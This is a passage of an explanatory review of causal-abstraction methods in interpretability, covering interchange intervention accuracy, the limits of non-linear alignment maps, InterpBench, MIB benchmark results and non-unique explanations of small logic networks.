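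The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. The test inputs were new random numbers, so the map can't have just memorised the answers to its training pairs. It must have learned something about comparing objects, which the random network had never learned to do.

For the algorithm that stores only the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although a perfect map should exist for it too. The reversible network never exceeded 55% even on the swaps it was trained on when it used the full training set, but it reached over 99% on them when there were only 1,000. This suggests that the map was large enough to memorise a thousand cases but too small for the much more complicated function that the theorem describes.

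Measurements of the hidden states help explain the difficulty. In the third layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on both equalities were on average 0.00033 apart. The closest two that differed on at least one equality were 0.015 apart, about 45 times as far. The trained network still distinguishes individual objects, but only by tiny differences that a map would have to magnify.

### Language models that can't do the task

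The second set of experiments used the task with sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only variable records which of the two names appears again as the giver, and the algorithm outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with all four by using a reversible network as the map. The alignment was perfect at every size when the models had random weights. After full training, the two smallest models scored lower on alignment than their untrained versions. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

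These maps were hard to train. For the untrained 31M model, the training loss hardly moved between 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps could easily have concluded that no alignment existed.

The perfect scores on untrained models also depended on overlap between the training and test names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested only on names absent from training, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410M model. The trained model still scored 100% with the non-linear map and reasonably high with an orthogonal one.

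The results with new names suggest that the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names. The trained model represents the variable in a way that carries over to other names, so the map has less to learn. But maps for untrained networks don't always fail on new inputs. In the equality task, a map for random weights scored over 80% on new inputs drawn from the same distribution.

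### Why simpler maps work later in training

The Pythia models come with saved copies from different stages of training, so Sutter and colleagues could test how complex a map each stage needs. The 410M model starts to learn the name task at about step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. One with four layers did almost as well, except for a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on how common each word is and largely ignoring context. Networks with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to 100% only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

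A likely explanation is that an untrained network preserves the information in its input but scrambles it, so the map has to compute the variable. During training, the network learns to compute values that help it answer, which must be in a form its later layers can use. Those layers begin by taking weighted sums, so training may make useful values easier to find with a linear map.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies this process mathematically. In networks with a smooth activation function called erf, the final result can come close to the theoretical prediction for linear networks. Networks with ReLU can differ greatly from that prediction, so the form that training produces may depend on the type of network.

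Representations don't always become simpler as training continues. In another task, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to apply the rule (A and B) or (B and C), where A, B and C each say whether a pair of objects matches. The algorithm under test stores two variables, "A and B" and "B and C". In the last two layers, its score with simple maps rose early in training and then fell, while its score with reversible networks as maps stayed close to 100%. The researchers suggest that the network may have started with a simple representation and later developed a non-linear one. These layers may instead have come to hold mainly the final answer, with the reversible network recomputing the two variables from the remaining information.

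### An earlier dispute about probes

Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A powerful probe can compute the variable itself. If a layer keeps all the information in its input, a large enough probe can learn the whole task from it, even if the network has computed no part of the task.

The theorem shows that changing the activations isn't enough to solve this problem when the map is unrestricted. A swap succeeds only if the network's output responds correctly, but an unrestricted map can compute the correct output and then set the activations to values that produce it.

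Sutter and colleagues list several solutions that researchers proposed for probes:

- Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the probe a control task with arbitrary labels, to measure how much it could memorise.
- Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy at many levels of probe complexity instead of choosing one level.
- Voita and Titov (2020) measured how concisely the labels can be described with the help of the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

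None of these ideas settled the argument. Control tasks have already been useful for alignments, as the "dog" and "give" experiment showed, and the other two ideas would also apply. For example, researchers could report how many training pairs a map needs to reach 90% accuracy. A map for an untrained network should usually need more pairs than one for a trained network, because it has more to learn.

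### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the small "and" network, allowing only rotations lowers the score for the wrong algorithm from 100% to at most 81.25%, although other linear maps can reach 87.5%. In experiments with larger networks, orthogonal maps also distinguish layers and algorithms that reversible networks don't. Orthogonal maps preserve distances, so they can't magnify the tiny differences between objects in the third layer of the equality network.

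*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes a similar limit in its definition of a representation, requiring that the linear maps into and out of the representation never make a vector longer. The paper also notes that more than one alignment map can exist between the same two models, so limiting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones is reasonable if networks store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list studies that used linear methods successfully for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and other tasks. These results show that linear maps are often good enough, but the studies assumed linear variables from the start, so they would have missed any that were stored nonlinearly.

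Not every network stores its variables linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length of the vector. Because the same directions carry both variables, no rotation can put the two in separate coordinates. Researchers first thought that a model trained on the board game Othello stored the board non-linearly, but others later found a linear representation. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

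A curved representation doesn't necessarily require a nonlinear alignment map. Language models can store the days of the week as points on a circle, for example. The circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can isolate it with two coordinates, and swapping both moves the whole point from one run to another.

Curvature matters more when researchers create new values by moving along a straight line between two points. The slides for the workshop *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026) summarise experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues in which straight lines cut through the inside of the curve and made the model's answers jump between distant values. Following the curve moved the answers smoothly from one value to the next. An interchange intervention avoids this problem if it swaps all the dimensions the curve occupies, because the new value comes from a real run of the model.

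Linear maps can also give misleadingly high scores. DAS beat chance on very wide random networks, and in the Pythia experiments the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the variable they are looking for is linear. They lean towards thinking it is linear in the name task because the orthogonal map's scores closely follow the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally.

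The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the restrictions from theories of language instead. A theory of speech sounds or word structure could predict how certain variables should be related, and researchers could reject any map that breaks those relations. This would make the restrictions testable, but only for tasks where such a theory exists.

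### Accepting the theorem but asking for better explanations

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains the network well. They define implementation relative to a chosen set of maps, such as only linear maps or all invertible maps. Even when all maps are allowed, they are willing to accept that the network implements the algorithm.

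In one of their examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality computes two values, m for whether the first pair matches and a for the final answer. Its output copies a and ignores m. We can re-express these values by keeping m and replacing a with "m equals a", which is true exactly when the second pair matches. In the new coordinates, the circuit appears to store whether each pair matches.

Suppose m is true and a is false in the base run, so the new coordinates are (true, false). If m is false in the source, swapping it in gives (false, false). The second coordinate is still false, which means a must differ from m, so converting back makes a true. The circuit then outputs true, as the algorithm predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other pair. But m has no effect on the output in the circuit itself, so the swap worked only because the conversion changed a.

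Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that even this kind of map has some value, because it gives complete control over the circuit. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the first pair didn't match can set that variable and get the right answer. They agree that many people would hesitate to say the circuit uses the algorithm, but they think this is because the algorithm is a poor explanation.

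Philosophers had a similar debate about physical objects. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any object implements almost any computation. Later definitions required the causes and effects inside the object to match those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even to definitions with this requirement.

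They also say that Sutter's group found the necessary maps very hard to learn, even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true of the algorithm that stores only the first object. But for the algorithms that store equalities, and for the name task, the learned maps often scored close to 100%. The difficulty of training therefore doesn't reliably rule out bad explanations.

### Testing on new kinds of input

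Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a network will do in untested situations. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. An artificial map that fits only the original cases gives no reason to expect success on new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite the experiment with dollar and lira prices, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

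The Pythia experiment with new names tests this idea most directly, and it separated the trained model from the untrained one even with a non-linear map. The choice of new inputs matters, though. New sentences with familiar names didn't separate the two models, and neither did new random objects in the equality task.

A simple map can also fail on new inputs. For example, suppose a network copies its first input to its output and ignores its second. If every test input is (0, 0) or (1, 1), an algorithm that copies a single input will fit perfectly even if we align that input with the network's second input. But on the new input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

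The map in this example doesn't transform anything, so limiting its complexity wouldn't help. Restricting the explanation to cases where the two inputs are equal would make its predictions correct, but it would still be wrong about which input causes the output. Only a test in which the two inputs have different values can reveal the mistake.

### Comparing with untrained networks and simpler maps

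Another possible remedy is to subtract the score that the same kind of map reaches on an untrained network. On the equality task, this would reduce a score close to 100% to less than 20 points. On the name task, the trained 410M model would get about zero, because the trained and untrained versions both score about 100%. The fully trained 31M and 70M models would get negative scores.

The trained model can have the variable even when it scores no higher than the untrained model. The 410M model solves the task, and its alignment also works on new names. If the map is powerful enough to score 100% on any model, the difference is zero whether or not the trained model has the variable. The comparison is useful with simpler maps or new names, where the untrained model scores much lower.

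Researchers can also plot IIA against the complexity of the map. If a trained model reaches 100% with a one-layer map and its untrained version needs four layers, training has made the variable easier to find. The plot doesn't show how much complexity is acceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure complexity. The number of layers, their width and the amount of training data could all give different rankings. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one.

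A convincing study would use the simplest map that reaches a high score, repeat the same search both on an untrained network and for a rival algorithm, and compute all the scores on inputs with new names or objects. If the untrained network or the rival algorithm scores almost as high, much of the original score probably comes from the map's flexibility.

### Non-linear changes that preserve an alignment

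Some non-linear changes to the coordinates are harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts from a correct alignment in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and examines how much we can change the coordinates without spoiling any alignment that uses those blocks.

Two kinds of change provably preserve every possible alignment. We can transform the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, including non-linearly, and we can rearrange the coordinates as long as we keep track of which variable each one belongs to. Any change that can't be built from these two will break at least one possible alignment.

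Their example of an unsafe change has two variables, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and y2, which equals x2. We can set x1 to 0 in the original coordinates without looking at x2, but in the new ones we have to set y1 to the value of y2 instead of a fixed value. We also need both new coordinates to recover x1. The circuit that computes m and a has the same problem, because changing m in the new coordinates means rewriting a to suit the base input.

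Mixing blocks doesn't break every alignment. In another of their examples, the first variable depends only on whether x1 and x2 differ. Flipping both whenever x3 is 1 mixes in a coordinate from another block but never changes whether x1 and x2 differ, so this alignment still holds.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known variables. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. The researchers changed one variable in the reference network and transferred the change to these four with a separate linear map (plus a constant) for each block. The error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

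Given this result, the concern is maps that mix blocks, rather than non-linear maps in general, since a linear map such as a rotation can also mix blocks. Yet mixing neurons is sometimes necessary to find the right variables, as in the "and" network that needed a 20-degree rotation. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the correct blocks are already known, whereas someone studying a trained network has to find them. During that search, an unrestricted map can create blocks for almost any algorithm, and the theorem about safe changes would then preserve the wrong alignment just as it would a correct one.

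## Tests on networks whose algorithm is known

For most trained networks, nobody knows the true algorithm, so researchers can't check whether a high IIA means the alignment is correct. In a ground-truth network, they know the algorithm and where each variable is stored, so they can test whether the true alignment scores high and wrong ones score low. Researchers can set the weights of such a network by hand, compile them from a program, or train the network until swaps change its output as they would in a chosen algorithm.

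### Weights set by hand

The equality network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand works by comparing two differences. A simplified version encodes each shape as one number: 0 for a triangle, 1 for a square and 2 for a pentagon. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

r1 = ReLU(w − x), r2 = ReLU(x − w)

r3 = ReLU(y − z), r4 = ReLU(z − y)

The sum u = r1 + r2 is the size of the difference between w and x, and v = r3 + r4 is the size of the difference between y and z. The later layers compute

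q = |u − v| − 0.9 × (u + v).

(The original uses 1 − ε instead of 0.9, where ε is a small number.) If exactly one pair matches, either u or v is zero and q is a tenth of the other, so q is positive. If both pairs match, q is zero, and if neither does, q is negative. The network outputs "false" when q is positive and "true" otherwise.

To swap "first pair matches", we copy r1 and r2 from the source. This gives u its source value and leaves v at its base value, and each is zero exactly when its pair matches. We therefore know, without running any swaps, that the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. We can also work out what wrong alignments score over all 6,561 input pairs.

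| Variable tested | Neurons swapped | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| First pair matches | r1 and r2 (true alignment) | 100% |
| First pair matches | r1 only | 66.7% |
| First pair matches | r3 and r4 | 50.6% |
| First pair matches | None, or all four | 55.6% |
| Copy of the first object | r1 and r2 | 55.6% |

IIA passes this test because only the true alignment scores 100%, and the wrong algorithm in the last row scores no higher than swapping nothing. In the second row, the algorithm is right, but the alignment includes only r1, which carries part of the variable, and leaves out r2, which carries the rest. A researcher who saw only that row's 66.7% might reject a correct algorithm.

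### Programs compiled into transformers

Setting weights by hand is practical only for very small networks. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, automates the job for transformers. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a language built from operations that attention heads and MLPs can carry out, and Tracr computes weights that run it. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that match a particular symbol. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each matching token, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because Tracr assigns each step to a component, the researcher knows how the program aligns with the network.

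Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero, that no two features share the same directions, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. A search method could succeed on such a network simply because there are few places to look. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the activations to make them more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

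### Training a network to pass the swaps

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022 in the same paper as IIA, starts with an algorithm and an alignment and trains the network to fit them. The loss is

L = Σ Loss(A(b, X ← s), N(b, X ← s)), summed over the training pairs,

where Loss can be the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's answer. DAS uses the same comparison, but it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment map. IIT keeps the alignment fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Because the swapped run combines two ordinary runs, the weights before the swap receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.

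If the loss is zero on every possible pair, every swap of that variable succeeds. Every swap can also succeed while the loss is still positive, as happened with the small "and" network that went from 81.25% to 100% after one update.

IIT was originally meant to build better networks. Geiger and colleagues tested it on the four-digit image task, a navigation task and a sentence-inference task. Networks trained with IIT did better on new kinds of input than those given multi-task training or extra training data, and they followed the target algorithm more closely.

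For a ground-truth network, IIT has a weakness, because it never swaps the components that the alignment leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the function 3x + 2. Suppose the algorithm computes V = 3x and then outputs V + 2, and a network has three hidden values:

n1 = 3x, n2 = x, n3 = −x

The network's output is n1 + n2 + n3 + 2, and we align V with n1. With base x = 1 and source x = 4, swapping n1 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the algorithm's output. Because n2 and n3 cancel for every pair of inputs, IIA is 100%. But swapping n2, which should have no role, changes the output from 5 to 8. The network does extra computation that isn't part of the algorithm, and IIT doesn't penalize it.

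### The strict version and InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty. Strict IIT also swaps components that have no assigned variable, and trains the network to give the correct answer to the base anyway:

Strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, U ← s))

Here U is an unassigned component and y_b is the correct answer to the base input. In the example, this loss would push the effects of n2 and n3 towards zero. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly when nothing is swapped. For each pair, the procedure updates the network's weights using each of the three losses in turn.

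The researchers used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified algorithm for the task about Mary and John. Each compiled network serves as the algorithm, with its attention heads and MLPs as the variables. The trained network has more heads than the compiled one, so some of its heads have no assigned role.

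The 16 main networks were trained until both ordinary IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on validation inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps of unassigned components that leave the output unchanged. For comparison, a second set of networks was trained to 100% IIA without the strictness loss, and swapping their unassigned components often changed the output. In the strict set, the unassigned component with the largest effect changed the output in 9% of swaps, and most never changed it.

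Two further tests of the strict networks used interventions that were not part of training. The first replaced a component's activations with their average over the dataset, and unassigned components again had almost no effect. The second set the activations to zero, which in one network changed the output at least 75% of the time for half of the unassigned components, and every time for one of them.

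A component that adds the same value on every input can pass the first two tests and fail the third, zeroing. Swapping that value or replacing it with its average changes nothing, but later layers may depend on it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may therefore not be entirely correct. However, many researchers distrust zeroing because it can push activations far from their usual range.

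The recipe doesn't always work for new programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable networks. A network trained to follow an algorithm is a ground-truth network only if it passes such checks.

### Why training on swaps can't validate IIA

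If researchers train a network until its IIA is 100%, that score shows only that the training worked, not whether IIA is a good measure. Training also doesn't penalize any departure from the algorithm that IIA can't detect. The networks trained without the strictness loss had such departures, and the researchers found them only by measuring something else. Strict IIA has the same limitation for the strict networks, because it was also a training target.

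Hand-set and compiled networks avoid this circularity because we know their algorithms from how they were built, independently of any swap results. Researchers can still use trained networks to test whether a search method finds the alignment without being given it, or to test wrong alignments and rival algorithms that the training never rewarded.

Gupta and colleagues ran a test of the first kind with five methods for finding circuits. They did not test DAS, because their networks assign variables to whole components rather than to directions within them. To test it, they suggest training networks with variables in subspaces. They also found very small gradients in the networks trained to 100% on both scores, and suspect that this hurt some of the methods. DAS also depends on gradients, so it might fail on such a network for reasons that don't apply to ordinary networks.

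### The causal-variable track of MIB

One track of *MIB* ranks methods by how well they find the variables of a given algorithm. Its five tasks are multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, grade-school science questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities from RAVEL, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. *MIB* scores the last task by squared error and the other four by IIA.

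The table shows the 2025 baseline results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the mean IIA over all layers, in percent, with the IIA at the best layer in brackets. For the three middle methods, a search selected which neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features to swap.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
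| Colour question: position of answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour question: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Science question: position of answer | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Science question: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
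| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest mean in every row, and autoencoder features never have a higher mean than plain neurons. The best-layer scores are less useful for the answer letter, because swapping the whole vector already reaches 100%. By that layer the model has probably computed its answer, so swapping the whole vector also copies the letter.

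DAS was also the only baseline that learned its directions from the algorithm's answers, so its lead is no surprise. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined CausalGym's results and shows how much this training can matter. On ten of the grammar tasks, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation vector in all 90 combinations of task and model size. The other methods did so in 76 of 600 cases. A swap that has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector is doing more than moving information from the source. IIA can't detect this because it ignores margins.

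### Newer results on the same track

Only one team entered this track of the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues describe. It submitted two versions of DAS, one that adds the non-linear function tanh and one that adds a small neural network. The table shows both versions' scores on Llama-3.1 8B, in the same format.

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
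| City: continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Colour question: position of answer | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |

The gains on the city facts are large, but the score for the carry didn't improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map could find a variable that the model doesn't contain, as the theorem about unrestricted maps implies, and they ask for more controls. The theorem may apply less directly here than it seems, because the small network is active only during training. If the final swaps use only the learned rotation, the small network changes how training searches for an alignment but not what kinds of alignment it can find.

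In November 2026, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* ran tests on science questions without using the correct answers. Its swaps predicted the model's own answers, including its mistakes, better than swaps in a subspace trained on the correct answers.

### Which of these tasks have a known algorithm

None of the tasks in the causal-variable track has a truly known algorithm. We know the correct answers, and we know that the proposed algorithms produce them, but the models are ordinary language models that learned their own methods. The evidence for the hypotheses varies:

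- **Colour and science questions.** The algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. High scores on pairs that separate position from letter support this order of steps. The algorithm uses a lookup table for the first step, so it doesn't explain how the model finds the position.
- **Mary and John.** Researchers had already studied GPT-2's method for this task in detail, and *MIB* fitted its algorithm to that model's outputs. But Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published circuit affect the answer more than some inside it. Swapping the MLP in the first layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, and the original study had not examined that MLP.
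- **City facts.** The algorithm shares RAVEL's doubtful assumption that a city's attributes are separate variables.
- **Addition.** *MIB* itself says that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. Llama's higher score may be due to how it reads numbers, since it is the only one of the tested models that treats a multi-digit number as a single token.

The benchmark can rank methods on variables that a model has, but it can't show why a score is low. If DAS scores 65% for the carry, DAS may have failed to find the carry variable, or the model may not have one. Testing DAS on a network whose algorithm is known would distinguish between these explanations.

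*MIB* includes one network with a known circuit, but only in its other track, which tests methods for finding important connections. There, one method did poorly despite doing well on a natural network. The method measures each connection's effect directly by patching it. On GPT-2, whose true circuit nobody knows, it was among the best at finding circuits that behave like the full model. On the network with a known circuit, the probability that it ranked a true connection above a false one was only 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random rankings and 0.81 for the best method. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because patching is slow and the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

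### Several perfect algorithms for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic tasks such as XOR and searched for every explanation that would pass the usual tests. If IIA identified the algorithm, only one explanation should pass.

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons. For each candidate algorithm, they tried every way of assigning its intermediate variables to groups of neurons and measured IIA. They tested two algorithms:

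- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They found 159 perfect alignments between them, with some for each algorithm.

We can see how this is possible by building a network that follows both. Let every neuron hold 0 or 1. The first hidden layer computes

n1 = not (A and B), n2 = A or B, n3 = A

and the second computes

m1 = n1 and n2 and n3, m2 = n1 and n2 and not n3.

The output is "m1 or m2". On ordinary inputs, m1 equals "A and not B" and m2 equals "B and not A", so swaps in the second layer always match the second algorithm. But "m1 or m2" also equals "n1 and n2", whatever n3 is, so swaps of n1 or n2 always match the first algorithm, and both algorithms score 100%.

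In this network, the two explanations describe different layers, and both are correct. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations incompatible because they explain the same behaviour with different steps. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have found the only algorithm, but it doesn't show that either alignment is false.

Some of the other counts also overstate the disagreement. For a second XOR network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas and found four that aligned perfectly, with 12 alignments in total.

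| Formula | Perfect alignments |
|---|---|
| not (A and B), and (A or B) | 2 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)] | 2 |
| not [(A and B) or not (A or B)], and (A or B) | 4 |
| not {[(A and B) or not (A or B)] or not (A or B)} | 4 |

The first two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether some values are negated. The same is true of the last two. The last two also compute XOR and then combine it with "A or B", which can't change the result. All 12 alignments place "A and B" (or its negation) in the same neuron. It remains unclear which of two neurons holds "A or B" and whether the network takes a redundant extra step.

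The larger experiments leave out trivial variations such as negated steps, but a network can still have many perfect alignments. With three neurons per hidden layer, networks had an average of 2.7 algorithms that aligned perfectly and about ten perfect alignments. When the researchers increased the layer size from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments, among networks with at least one, rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

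Training a network on several logic tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the inputs made no significant difference. Larger models learn many tasks but also have far more neurons, so we can't tell from these results whether they would have more perfect alignments or fewer. The logic tasks are an unusually weak test, because two true-or-false inputs give only 16 input pairs for each variable.

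### Whether explanations have to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a practical reply to their own results, which is that if an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so too. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

This reply works well for the network with n1 and m1, because someone who wants to change its output can use either algorithm, as long as they intervene on the layer it describes. The reply works less well if they want to predict the effect of a different kind of change. For example, if we disable n1 by setting it to 0, the first algorithm correctly predicts that the output will always be false, but the second makes no prediction because it has no variable for n1.

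Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for people who want a unique explanation. They argue that choosing the simplest candidate isn't enough, because it would be odd to reject a very different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. They recommend moving closer to full causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. The strictness loss in InterpBench is a limited version of this idea.

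### False positives and false negatives

Tests on networks whose algorithm is known have produced both false positives, where an alignment that misdescribes the network has a high IIA, and false negatives, where an algorithm that the network does follow has a low IIA. These tests are too few and too small to give reliable error rates.

| Network | What we know about it | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with IIT but no strictness loss | Unassigned components also affect the output | 100% |
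| Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network | The swapped direction doesn't normally carry the value | 100% |
| Random weights, with a complex non-linear map | The network never learned the task | Over 80% |
| Simplified equality network, swapping r1 only | It follows the algorithm, but r2 is missing from the alignment | 66.7% |
| "And" network rotated by 20 degrees, swapping a neuron | It stores both inputs, but in rotated coordinates | 93.75% |

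The first three rows are false positives. IIA depends only on the output after the chosen activations are swapped, so it doesn't detect extra computation elsewhere or show whether a swap used the network's normal route. The multiple explanations of the XOR networks are false positives only if a researcher takes 100% to mean that no other algorithm fits.

The last two rows are false negatives caused by the alignment. If a network follows an algorithm exactly and the alignment is exactly right, every swap succeeds by definition. So when a correct algorithm scores low, the researcher has looked in the wrong part of the network, left out part of the variable or used the wrong kind of map. We can find out which when we know the network's algorithm, but with a language model we can only search again, and if the score is low again, we still won't know whether the algorithm or the alignment is wrong.
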